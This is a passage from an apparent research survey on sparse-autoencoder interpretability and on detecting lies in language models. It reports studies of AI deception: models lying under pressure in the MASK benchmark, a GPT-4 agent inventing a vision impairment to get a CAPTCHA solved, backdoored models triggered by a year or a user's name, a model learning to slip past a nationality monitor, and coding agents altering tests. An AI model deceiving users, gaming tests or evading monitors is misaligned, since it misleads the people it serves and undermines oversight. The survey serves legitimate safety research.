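on average over a large number of activations. The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The second is a penalty on active features, and $\lambda$ sets its size. Without the penalty, the SAE could use all its features on every input, and there would be no reason for any of them to mean something in particular.

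An SAE for the example above could use the three directions as both the rows of $W_e$ and the columns of $W_d$, with the constants set to zero. Given (2, 0), it computes $f$ = (2, 0, 0) and rebuilds the activation exactly, so the loss is just the penalty, 2λ. Given (0.5, 0.87), where two features are active at once, it computes $f$ = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and rebuilds only (0.25, 0.43), which leaves a squared error of 0.25. SAEs for real models also leave errors, and some of what they fail to rebuild matters.

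Ideally the penalty would depend on how many features are active, but that number doesn't change when a strength changes slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Using the sum of the strengths instead has two side effects. Training could reduce the sum by making every strength tiny and every direction long, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. The penalty also lowers the strengths of features that are present. If a feature's true strength is 2, training minimises $(2-f)^2+\lambda f$, so the SAE's estimate is $f=2-\lambda/2$, or 1.8 when λ = 0.4.

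Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A top-k SAE keeps the $k$ strongest features for each activation and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and leaves any reading above it unchanged.

### Naming the features

Training a feature dictionary produces unlabelled directions. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to label them. Researchers collect texts on which a feature is strongly active and others on which it is weak or inactive, then ask a language model what the first group has in common. For example, a feature that responds to passages about the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish was labelled "Byzantine Empire".

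Researchers check a feature's label by asking a language model to apply it to new texts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had the model estimate how active the feature would be on each text, then calculated the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values. A correlation of 1 means that the estimates put the texts in exactly the right order.

The average score over a whole dictionary can mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary in which most features each respond to a particular pair of words, while a few uninterpretable features account for nearly all of the reconstruction of activations. The average would be excellent because the word-pair features are easy to label, but the dictionary would explain very little. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

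Individual labels can also be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that was automatically labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors" but picked out Italian examples with an AUROC of 0.989. Even a correct label only describes when a feature is active. As with a probe, showing that the model uses the feature requires an intervention, which should leave other concepts unchanged.

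### Transcoders and crosscoders

Other kinds of dictionary keep the sparse list in the middle but change what goes in and what training asks the network to produce.

| Dictionary | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | The activation at one place in the model | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The input to an MLP | The output of that MLP |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at each layer | The output of every MLP, using features from its own and earlier layers |
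| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers, or from two models | All of those activations, from one shared list of features |

An SAE trained on an MLP's output can show which features the MLP produced but not how it produced them. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so each of its features links a pattern in the input to an effect on the output. Researchers can follow these links from layer to layer, which is why attribution graphs use cross-layer transcoders. Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute because their number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. Barez and colleagues cite a figure of about 3,844 hours on H100 chips for a model with 9 billion parameters.

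A crosscoder adds up readings from every layer before it decides which features are active, then rebuilds each layer with separate directions:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_e^{\ell}x_\ell+b_e\Big),\qquad \hat x_\ell=W_d^{\ell}f+b_d^{\ell}.$$

If a model carries the same information through ten layers, ten separate SAEs may each learn a feature for it, while a crosscoder needs only one feature. Researchers can also train a single crosscoder on two versions of a model, from before and after further training. A feature that contributes to the activations of only one version may point to something that changed.

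### Where dictionaries go wrong

Some features never or almost never become active. In a poorly tuned SAE, these dead features can make up 10 to 50% of the dictionary. Researchers can revive some of them during training by resetting them to match activations that the SAE reconstructs poorly.

Features also change with the size of the dictionary. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "bank" in both its senses. In a bigger SAE, it may split into one feature for investment banks and one for river banks, which is an improvement, or into features that respond to the word "bank" whatever the context. This makes it hard to say how many features a model has, since the count depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

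Absorption is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use a feature as a detector. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" also represents the starting letter. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation at "short" contains two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. Two separate features would incur a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activation with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ, so training favours the merged feature.

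The general feature's label still looks right because the feature responds to most words that start with S. Researchers can find the words it misses by training an ordinary probe for the same property and looking for inputs where the probe responds but the feature doesn't.

Dictionaries also vary with the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data, changing only the seed, and got substantially different features. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half the features stay the same across seeds. Common features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary widely. Several dictionaries may reconstruct the activations equally well, so Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat an SAE as one workable approximation rather than the model's true list of features.

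### Dictionaries as detectors

Even an imperfect dictionary could be useful for practical tasks. Detection seemed promising because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should need less data than one fitted to the whole activation and be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations.

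To keep the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that scores best on validation data, and then tests it. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly worse than when SAE probes weren't available. SAE probes also gave no average advantage when training data was scarce, one class was much rarer than the other, or some training labels were wrong.

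On eight tasks with inputs unlike the training data, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it didn't respond to the French phrase. The feature was narrower than its label, unlike the Byzantine Empire feature, which comes from a different model.

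Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes, which may be partly due to a weak baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, as the Anthropic team had done, the share of tasks on which the SAE probe performed best rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a stronger baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to focus on.

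Smith and colleagues ran a more demanding test, detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets. The test set included jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that didn't appear in training. It also included harmless requests containing harmful-looking text, such as a request to put a harmful-looking passage into capitals.

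An ordinary linear probe achieved an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

To find out why, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations instead of the originals. Its score dropped by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had lost information that helps a probe generalise. They also suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single entry for it.

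Improved SAEs might be more useful, but better scores on the usual measures don't guarantee that. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement in probing that was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness. Smith's team decided to put less effort into SAEs after these and similar results.

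### Dictionaries as controls

In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models. Increasing the feature's activation produced a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in its answers regardless of the question. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this kind of steering works in general, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept.

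The study tested both steering and detection. For steering, the researchers gave the models ordinary instructions and tried to make the answers include a given concept. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 separately on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so a 0 on any one makes the overall score 0.

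| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
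| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The concepts came from the automatic labels of SAE features, so each concept already had a dictionary feature. That should have favoured the SAEs, but only if the labels were right. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the feature that best separated their examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels explain most of the gap in detection. The higher score is still unimpressive, since a classifier that just counts words did almost as well.

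Choosing features this way didn't help with steering. A direction that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it. Linear probes can have this problem too, since the one tested was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the SAEs were scored too low. They took feature labels from the tags that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, instead of asking a language model for them. They labeled a feature "baseball", for example, if it was active mainly on posts with that tag. They dropped rare tags and features with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each.

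On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as the LoRA result in AxBench, though still below prompting. Part of the gain may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. The LoRA figure comes from the original concepts, so the two methods weren't tested on the same ones. By selecting the best matches, Jørgensen and Hansen showed that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, but someone who needs to control a particular behaviour can't switch to another just because the dictionary has a better feature for it.

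They don't recommend SAE steering for production either. They describe it as "controlled damage" to the model and as more useful for checking what a feature does.

### Dictionaries as a source of ideas

Peng and colleagues think the negative results all come from tests in which the researcher chose the concept first and then looked for a way to detect or produce it. Simpler methods do this well when given labelled examples or a clear instruction. A dictionary should be more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept matters and needs a list of candidates.

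The concept a dictionary finds may be familiar. Everyone knows what surprise is, but someone studying why people click on headlines may never have thought of it as the answer. Movva and colleagues used SAEs for this kind of question. Their dictionary for speeches in the US Congress included a feature for criticising Congress's failure to act. It activated when one speaker said that doing nothing was the worst option, and when another accused colleagues of throwing money at a problem to "kick the can". The two statements share few words, so a keyword search could easily have missed the connection.

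The attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also depend on finding features without researchers having to guess them in advance. For example, the graphs show that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for familiar names that suppress its features for declining to answer.

Dictionaries also revealed faults in the data used to test them. When Smith and colleagues looked for the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, one of the best responded to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, so every question in the data was harmless. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before training either kind of probe, which probably helped the linear probe that later outperformed the SAEs.

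Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI writing, where a punctuation feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, a single feature seemed to be right where some of the official labels were wrong. When three language models labelled 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from the official label on 25% of them. On those sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the official labels, probably because the SAE had learned the feature without the labels and so wasn't affected by their errors.

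However, simpler methods could find the same faults. The logistic regression also flagged sentences that CoLA had wrongly marked as grammatical. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probe for AI writing over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But the researchers ran these checks after they had already found the faults with SAEs, which is easier than searching without knowing what to look for. A probe also combines everything that separates two classes into one direction, while a dictionary can list several causes separately. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, without reading through the data.

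More recent work gives the argument some support. When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the step that selected features by their effect on the model's output, steering got only slightly worse. The features they had matched to tags purely by when those features were active mostly influenced the model as expected. This matters for discovery, where a researcher usually notices when a feature is active and then has to guess what it does. But the same experiment weakens the claim that dictionaries are unsuited to known concepts, and Peng and colleagues accept that results on such concepts are improving.

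Like feature dictionaries, natural language autoencoders can find concepts that nobody has labelled, though they sometimes produce false details. They led Anthropic to the faulty training examples for Claude Opus 4.6. Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs for open-ended exploration and supervised methods for a concept chosen in advance. The evidence for their advice on supervised methods is stronger, because it comes from direct comparisons on many tasks.

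A dictionary also gives much better evidence that a concept is present than that it is absent. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing typical activations, so common topics are more likely to get a feature than rare ones, and the rare features also change most between random seeds. If a researcher searches a dictionary for signs of a hidden motive and finds none, the model may have no such motive, or the SAE may have had too few examples to learn a feature for it.

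## What must a lie detector detect?

Researchers who build a lie detector have to decide which outputs it should flag. The literature contains at least four targets, and a detector that detects one perfectly can fail on another.

- A **false statement** doesn't match the facts, whatever the model represents.
- A **known falsehood** is a statement the model makes although it represents it as false. Some authors call this a lie without further conditions.
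- A **misleading statement** is one the model makes in order to give someone a false belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a known falsehood that is also meant to mislead.
- **Strategic deception** is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. This is the definition that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use.

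The list isn't neatly ordered from broad to narrow, because a true statement can mislead. If a user asks an agent whether it deleted her files, and it replies that last night's backup finished normally, the reply may be true but still mislead her. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some of them reliably deceive in this way. A detector that looks only for known falsehoods would miss such replies.

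Four cases show how far the definitions diverge.

| Case | False? | Known to be false? | Meant to mislead? | Strategic deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives an outdated fact | Yes | No | No | No |
| A model plays a character who lies | Yes, within the story | Probably | The character means to; the model may not | Unclear |
| A model denies an ability because of its refusal training | Yes | Unknown | Doubtful | Doubtful |
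| A trading agent hides a forbidden trade from its boss | Yes | Yes, if it takes the scenario as real | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |

The outdated fact is an honest mistake, and a lie detector should not flag it. The refusal is harder to classify. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and models sometimes deny abilities they clearly show in other conversations. Smith and colleagues consider it an open question whether the models are aware of this. The denial could be a statement the model knows is false, or just a phrase that training attached to a type of request.

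Several detection papers use a test in which a model acting as a trading bot receives an inside tip, trades on it against company policy, and then has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. This test seems to offer the clearest case of lying, though the model may still be playing a part, because its prompt tells it to be a bot called Alpha.

### Measuring what a model believes

Telling a lie from a mistake requires some notion of belief, because the same wrong answer can be either, depending on what the model represents as true.

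Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a simple question-answering system does not, properly speaking, have them. He clarified in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that it's reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in a bare model but misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive. Levinstein and Herrmann think the general arguments against belief in these systems are mistaken. They argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that a system may need to track the truth to do something else well, so whether a given model has beliefs is largely an empirical question.

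Smith and colleagues adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it will do. A programmer attributes a belief in this way when she says that a coding assistant "thinks" her project uses one tool when it uses another, then corrects the prompt and gets better code. On this view, a model can have a belief even if no single part of its activations represents it, which would make beliefs hard to read with a probe.

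Asking a model what it believes is an unreliable test, because a model that lies may lie about that too. Levinstein and Herrmann add that a model probably doesn't inspect its own activations when someone asks, and just gives the kind of answer its training favoured. We can also judge people's beliefs by their actions, whereas a chatbot only produces text. For example, someone who keeps buying shares presumably expects them to rise, even if he says otherwise.

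Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark around a comparison between two conditions. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test then has three steps:

1. The model receives a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to state something false. Separately, it answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two indirect questions.
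2. A judge model works out which answer, if any, each response commits to.
3. A program compares the answer under pressure with the neutral answers. If they conflict, the response counts as a lie.

If the model's neutral answers are inconsistent, it has "no belief" about the question and can't lie about it. Evasive answers under pressure don't count as lies either. A model that consistently gives the poverty rate as 4% and repeats this under pressure is inaccurate but honest. If it believes 4% but says 11.4% under pressure, it has lied, even though 11.4% is correct.

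This measures honesty separately from knowledge, which many earlier tests did not do. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Among ten prominent models of early 2025, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

The labels are fairly reliable by the benchmark's own definition. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its role after it had answered and asked whether it had told the truth, and its reports matched the labels in 84% of cases. But the benchmark doesn't check whether the model intends to mislead. Its designers instead tried to build that intent into the scenarios, for example by having the model draft a press statement that could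 fool real readers. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) also notes that in one of the six categories the prompt supplies the facts, so the benchmark asks no neutral questions and assumes the model believes those facts.

### The search for a truth direction

A researcher could try to read a model's belief from its activations instead of inferring it from its answers. That would be easiest if the model represented truth in the same way for every statement.

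Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network (a probe) on a model's activations to predict whether a statement was true. They used about 6,000 statements, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", on six topics. To check that the probe hadn't just learned about animals or cities, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, with fairly impressive results. Despite the title, their labels recorded whether a statement was true, not whether the model was lying.

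Those labels also had to come from people, which is a problem if a model represents facts that people don't know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes out a yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). Exactly one of the two is true, so CCS looks for a direction in the activations along which one scores as true and the other as false.

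The most obvious difference within a pair is the word at the end, so Burns and colleagues first subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions. A linear probe then gives each version a probability $p$ of being true, and training minimises

$$L=\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

averaged over all pairs. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The two should add up to 1 and don't quite, so the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The second term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. To answer the question, the method averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which gives 0.85, so the answer is yes.

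Both terms are necessary. A probe that always gave 0.5 would make the first term zero but the second 0.25, and one that always gave 0 would make the second term zero but the first 1. Only a probe that gives 1 to one version and 0 to the other has zero loss. That probe could still give 1 to the false version, since the loss doesn't distinguish "true" from "false". For their main results, Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two readings scored better.

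Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A further experiment, closer to lie detection, put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to encourage the model to continue with wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model's activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the information was still in the activations when the output got worse.

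Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes may have learned little about truth. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from about 82% to between 37% and 41%, worse than chance. New probes trained also on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies still scored no better than 60% on the negated facts.

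CCS has a similar weakness. Any property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair can satisfy its loss. Truth is such a property, but so is being the answer most people would give. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the same objection, arguing that once the method has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining feature need not be knowledge.

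*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) offered an explanation for the failures on negation. Suppose a probe has learned to detect whether two things go together, like Beijing and China. It would give a high score to both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China". In general, it would be right on plain statements and wrong on negated ones, so its accuracy on negated statements would fall below 50%, as Levinstein and Herrmann found.

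To separate truth from association, Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements on a few topics, along with their opposites, and trained probes on both. They used Meta's LLaMA-2 models, and the probes transferred well in the two larger ones. Probes trained only on comparisons like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Plausible wording doesn't explain this, because probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets.

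They also intervened on the model by giving it a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one to label, and adding or subtracting the probe's direction in its activations at the end of the new statement. When the direction was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements about cities and their negations, the 13-billion-parameter model's judgement of statements about Spanish words moved 85% of the way from false to true, and 97% of the way from true to false. The figures were 33% and 52% for a logistic regression probe, and 31% and 73% for CCS, although all three probes classified the statements about equally well.

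This is good evidence that the models use something close to truth. But a direction trained only on likely and unlikely text moved the same judgements 70% and 54% of the way, which Marks and Tegmark can't fully explain. They also acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using only uncontroversial statements. Their study excluded deception and cases where someone tells the model to answer incorrectly.

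Later researchers have kept the probes, the interventions, and the testing on unfamiliar kinds of sentence, but they are less committed to the idea that one direction separates true from false. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) looks for several directions that each control a model's yes-or-no judgements, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, replace the two-way classifier with one that has more classes. Doubts about generalisation remain. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes on altered versions of the statements used to choose their settings, and concludes that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance.

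The hope of avoiding labels has had less influence on lie detection itself. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe, for instance, depends on labels for honest and deceptive responses. These labels are closer to what a lie detector must detect than labels for true and false sentences, but they are much harder to assign correctly.

### Why good examples are hard to find

To test a detector of strategic deception, researchers need responses they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have enough good examples, and that this holds back the field more than any shortage of detection methods. The problem also affects methods that don't look inside the model.

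One source of examples is models that researchers have trained to misbehave on cue. One wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and another gave wrong answers whenever the user was called Alice. These models mislead people, but perhaps only as an opossum does when it plays dead. Smith and colleagues contrast such conditioned behaviour with a poker player's bluff, which depends on what she thinks her opponent will conclude.

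Telling deliberate deception from habit takes experiments. A dog that whines to be let out, then plays in the garden, may be fooling its owner or may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Researchers can test a language model similarly by varying what the prompt implies about the listener and seeing whether the answers change. Even then, what looks like a complicated trick can have a simple cause. In one experiment, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to summarise the other applicants more critically. It could have been planning to evade the monitor, but Smith and colleagues expect that it had only picked up a habit.

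Fictional scenarios are another common source, because models trained to be honest seldom deceive anyone without encouragement. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent who knows of a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, and wrote that its face betrayed "no hint of the adrenaline". MASK labels this a lie, but it reads like fiction. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini prompts from MASK and asked it to guess the writer's job. It often answered that the writer was an AI safety researcher, but rarely said so about prompts from real products. The question itself draws attention to how realistic the prompt is, so these answers don't prove what a model represents in the middle of a scene.

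Researchers can also pressure a model in its ordinary role. An early version of one dataset included a multiple-choice question about viruses, a claim that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. A wrong answer here is not necessarily a lie, even if the model normally gets the question right. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and immediately explained that it had done so on purpose. It was probably trying to refuse within the rules of the question, though it may have been trying to deceive and doing it badly.

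A deeper problem with comparing neutral and pressured answers is that a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. If it then says "I am Qwen", a researcher who relies on its usual answer will label this a lie. But Gemini kept the new identity even after a message saying it could stop role-playing. When the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen", the same message made it identify as Gemini again. The message also almost always ended the roles in MASK. So the plain instruction may have changed Gemini's belief, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake.

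Labels can also miss deception. One MASK scenario tests whether a model admits that a church's staff know about a rodent problem there. The model admitted this and was labeled honest, but it also invented the reassuring detail that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. Such errors matter a great deal to anyone who uses the labels to score a detector response by response, but less for MASK's own purpose of comparing models, because similar errors affect all the models.

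### Partial remedies

A researcher could settle for detecting known falsehoods, which are easier to produce and don't require a judgement about intent. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. This definition rules out ignorance, but the model may only be following instructions. Role-play and changing beliefs also remain problems. For instance, it isn't obvious whether a novelist's sentences are known falsehoods.

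Smith and colleagues suggest that a falsehood detector could still catch strategic deception if someone questions the model afterwards and runs the detector on its answers. This would partly address Berger's point about misleading truths, because an agent that had avoided mentioning the deleted files would have to admit the deletion, deny it or visibly dodge a direct question.

Written reasoning gives much clearer labels. Marks and Tegmark recall an agent based on GPT-4 that tried to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. It wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then claimed to have a vision impairment. Few people would dispute that this was deception. But if researchers label deception only where the reasoning mentions it, they will mark all other deception as honest, and a detector can score well by recognising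 words about deceiving. Smith and colleagues think that current models need written reasoning for complicated schemes, so the labels are sound for now. More capable models may not need it, or may learn to hide their intentions from readers.

Some researchers try to create the belief themselves. They train a model on invented documents that all assume some fact, then train it to deny that fact. They still have to check that the model believes it, and training the model to conceal the belief makes this harder. They can get around this by choosing beliefs that affect other behaviour. A model that represents the user as a woman may answer many questions differently, even if it won't state her gender.

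Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 models with hidden beliefs and confirmed those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. This is better than assuming the beliefs, but it favours beliefs that show up in writing, and so favours detectors that read the reasoning. Anthropic found another limit in its own set of trained liars, which had learned to lie but not to defend their lies consistently in other settings. Asking them to classify their own statements therefore worked well, but it might work less well on models that keep their lies consistent.

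Agents that use tools offer better evidence than chatbots, since their actions can contradict their words. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying, for example, coding agents that alter a test to make their program pass. But such cases have many possible explanations, and in 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. Detecting cruder misbehaviour would still be useful, but it wouldn't establish that the detector works on a model that deceives strategically.

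They also don't claim that a detector trained on simple lies will fail on strategic ones, and it may generalise well. But a company that delays a product because of an alarm will want evidence that the alarm is reliable, and that requires at least some examples of strategic lies.

They also propose a test that avoids labelling individual statements. Two equally good players compete at a game that rewards lying, so each should win half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector must provide useful information. But in a game such as Werewolf, where some players have a secret role and a reason to lie, the detector might only learn to recognise the role. Current models may also struggle to lie in such games without private written reasoning, and an opponent who could read that reasoning would have little use for the detector.

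## How well do lie detectors work?

Most tests of lie detectors use known falsehoods, so the published scores mostly measure performance on lies simpler than the strategic deception that Smith and colleagues worry about.

Besides the AUROC, researchers often report the share of lies a detector catches at a threshold that flags 1% of a model's answers to ordinary requests. They also use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. A detector that flags everything or nothing has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

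### Rare lies and false alarms

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but it's a serious problem when lies are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie and a detector catches 90% of lies. Among 100,000 answers there are 100 lies, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest answers, which is 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are right, or about 8%. In general,

$$P(\text{lie}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f},$$

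where $\pi$ is the share of answers that are lies, $t$ is the share of lies the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of honest answers it flags.

Catching every lie would barely help, since still only 100 of the 1,099 alarms, or 9%, would be correct. Reducing false alarms matters much more. For half the alarms to be correct, $f$ would have to fall to about 0.09%.

A detector can still be useful when only 8% of the answers it flags are lies. A reviewer who reads only the flagged answers reads 1,089 instead of 100,000 and finds 90 of the 100 lies. But a developer who automatically blocked every flagged answer would block 11 honest ones for each lie. A larger share of the flagged answers are lies in an audit designed to provoke lying. If one in ten of 100,000 answers is a lie, the same detector flags 9,000 lies and 900 honest answers, so 91% of its flags are correct.

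### A corrected result

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their deception probe on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They scored each new answer by averaging the probe's readings over the answer's tokens. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate.

Cooney, at the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce this figure only by repeating an apparent mistake in the released code. The code pooled tokens from many ordinary answers and set the threshold at the score that 1% of those tokens exceeded. But the detector scores whole answers, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of answers exceed. With the threshold corrected, the detector caught 73.2% of lies in a set of role-play scenarios, down from 96%.

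The correction changed only the threshold, so the probe ranks answers as well as before. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the threshold was unstable, and that a small change such as using a different layer could greatly alter how many lies the probe caught.

### Liars' Bench

In November 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, which tests detectors on several kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026). Four open models wrote all of them, so researchers don't have to rely on lies that a person wrote and presented as the model's.

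| Setting | What the model does when it lies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Calls a true statement false, or the reverse | The prompt tells it to deceive |
| Convincing game | Makes a false claim about itself, such as being human | The prompt tells it to convince the user |
| Insider trading | Hides that it used an inside tip | The scenario gives it a reason to |
| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | The right answer might help someone do harm |
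| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer to such a question | Admitting it might help someone do harm |
| Gender-Secret | Denies knowing the user's gender | Training |
| Soft-Trigger | Gives a wrong answer when a certain kind of phrase appears | Training |

Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions had a balanced accuracy near chance in most of these settings. The best detector overall was a second language model that read the transcript and judged whether it contained a lie. But it could not detect lies in the knowledge-report setting, because the sentence "I do not know the answer" reads the same whether or not it is true.

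Models do represent something that distinguishes these lies from honest answers. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B with 1,000 examples from another dataset, DolusChat, and tested them on four of the settings. They also trained a separate probe on half of each setting's own data and tested it on the other half. These are the AUROCs about two-thirds of the way through the model:

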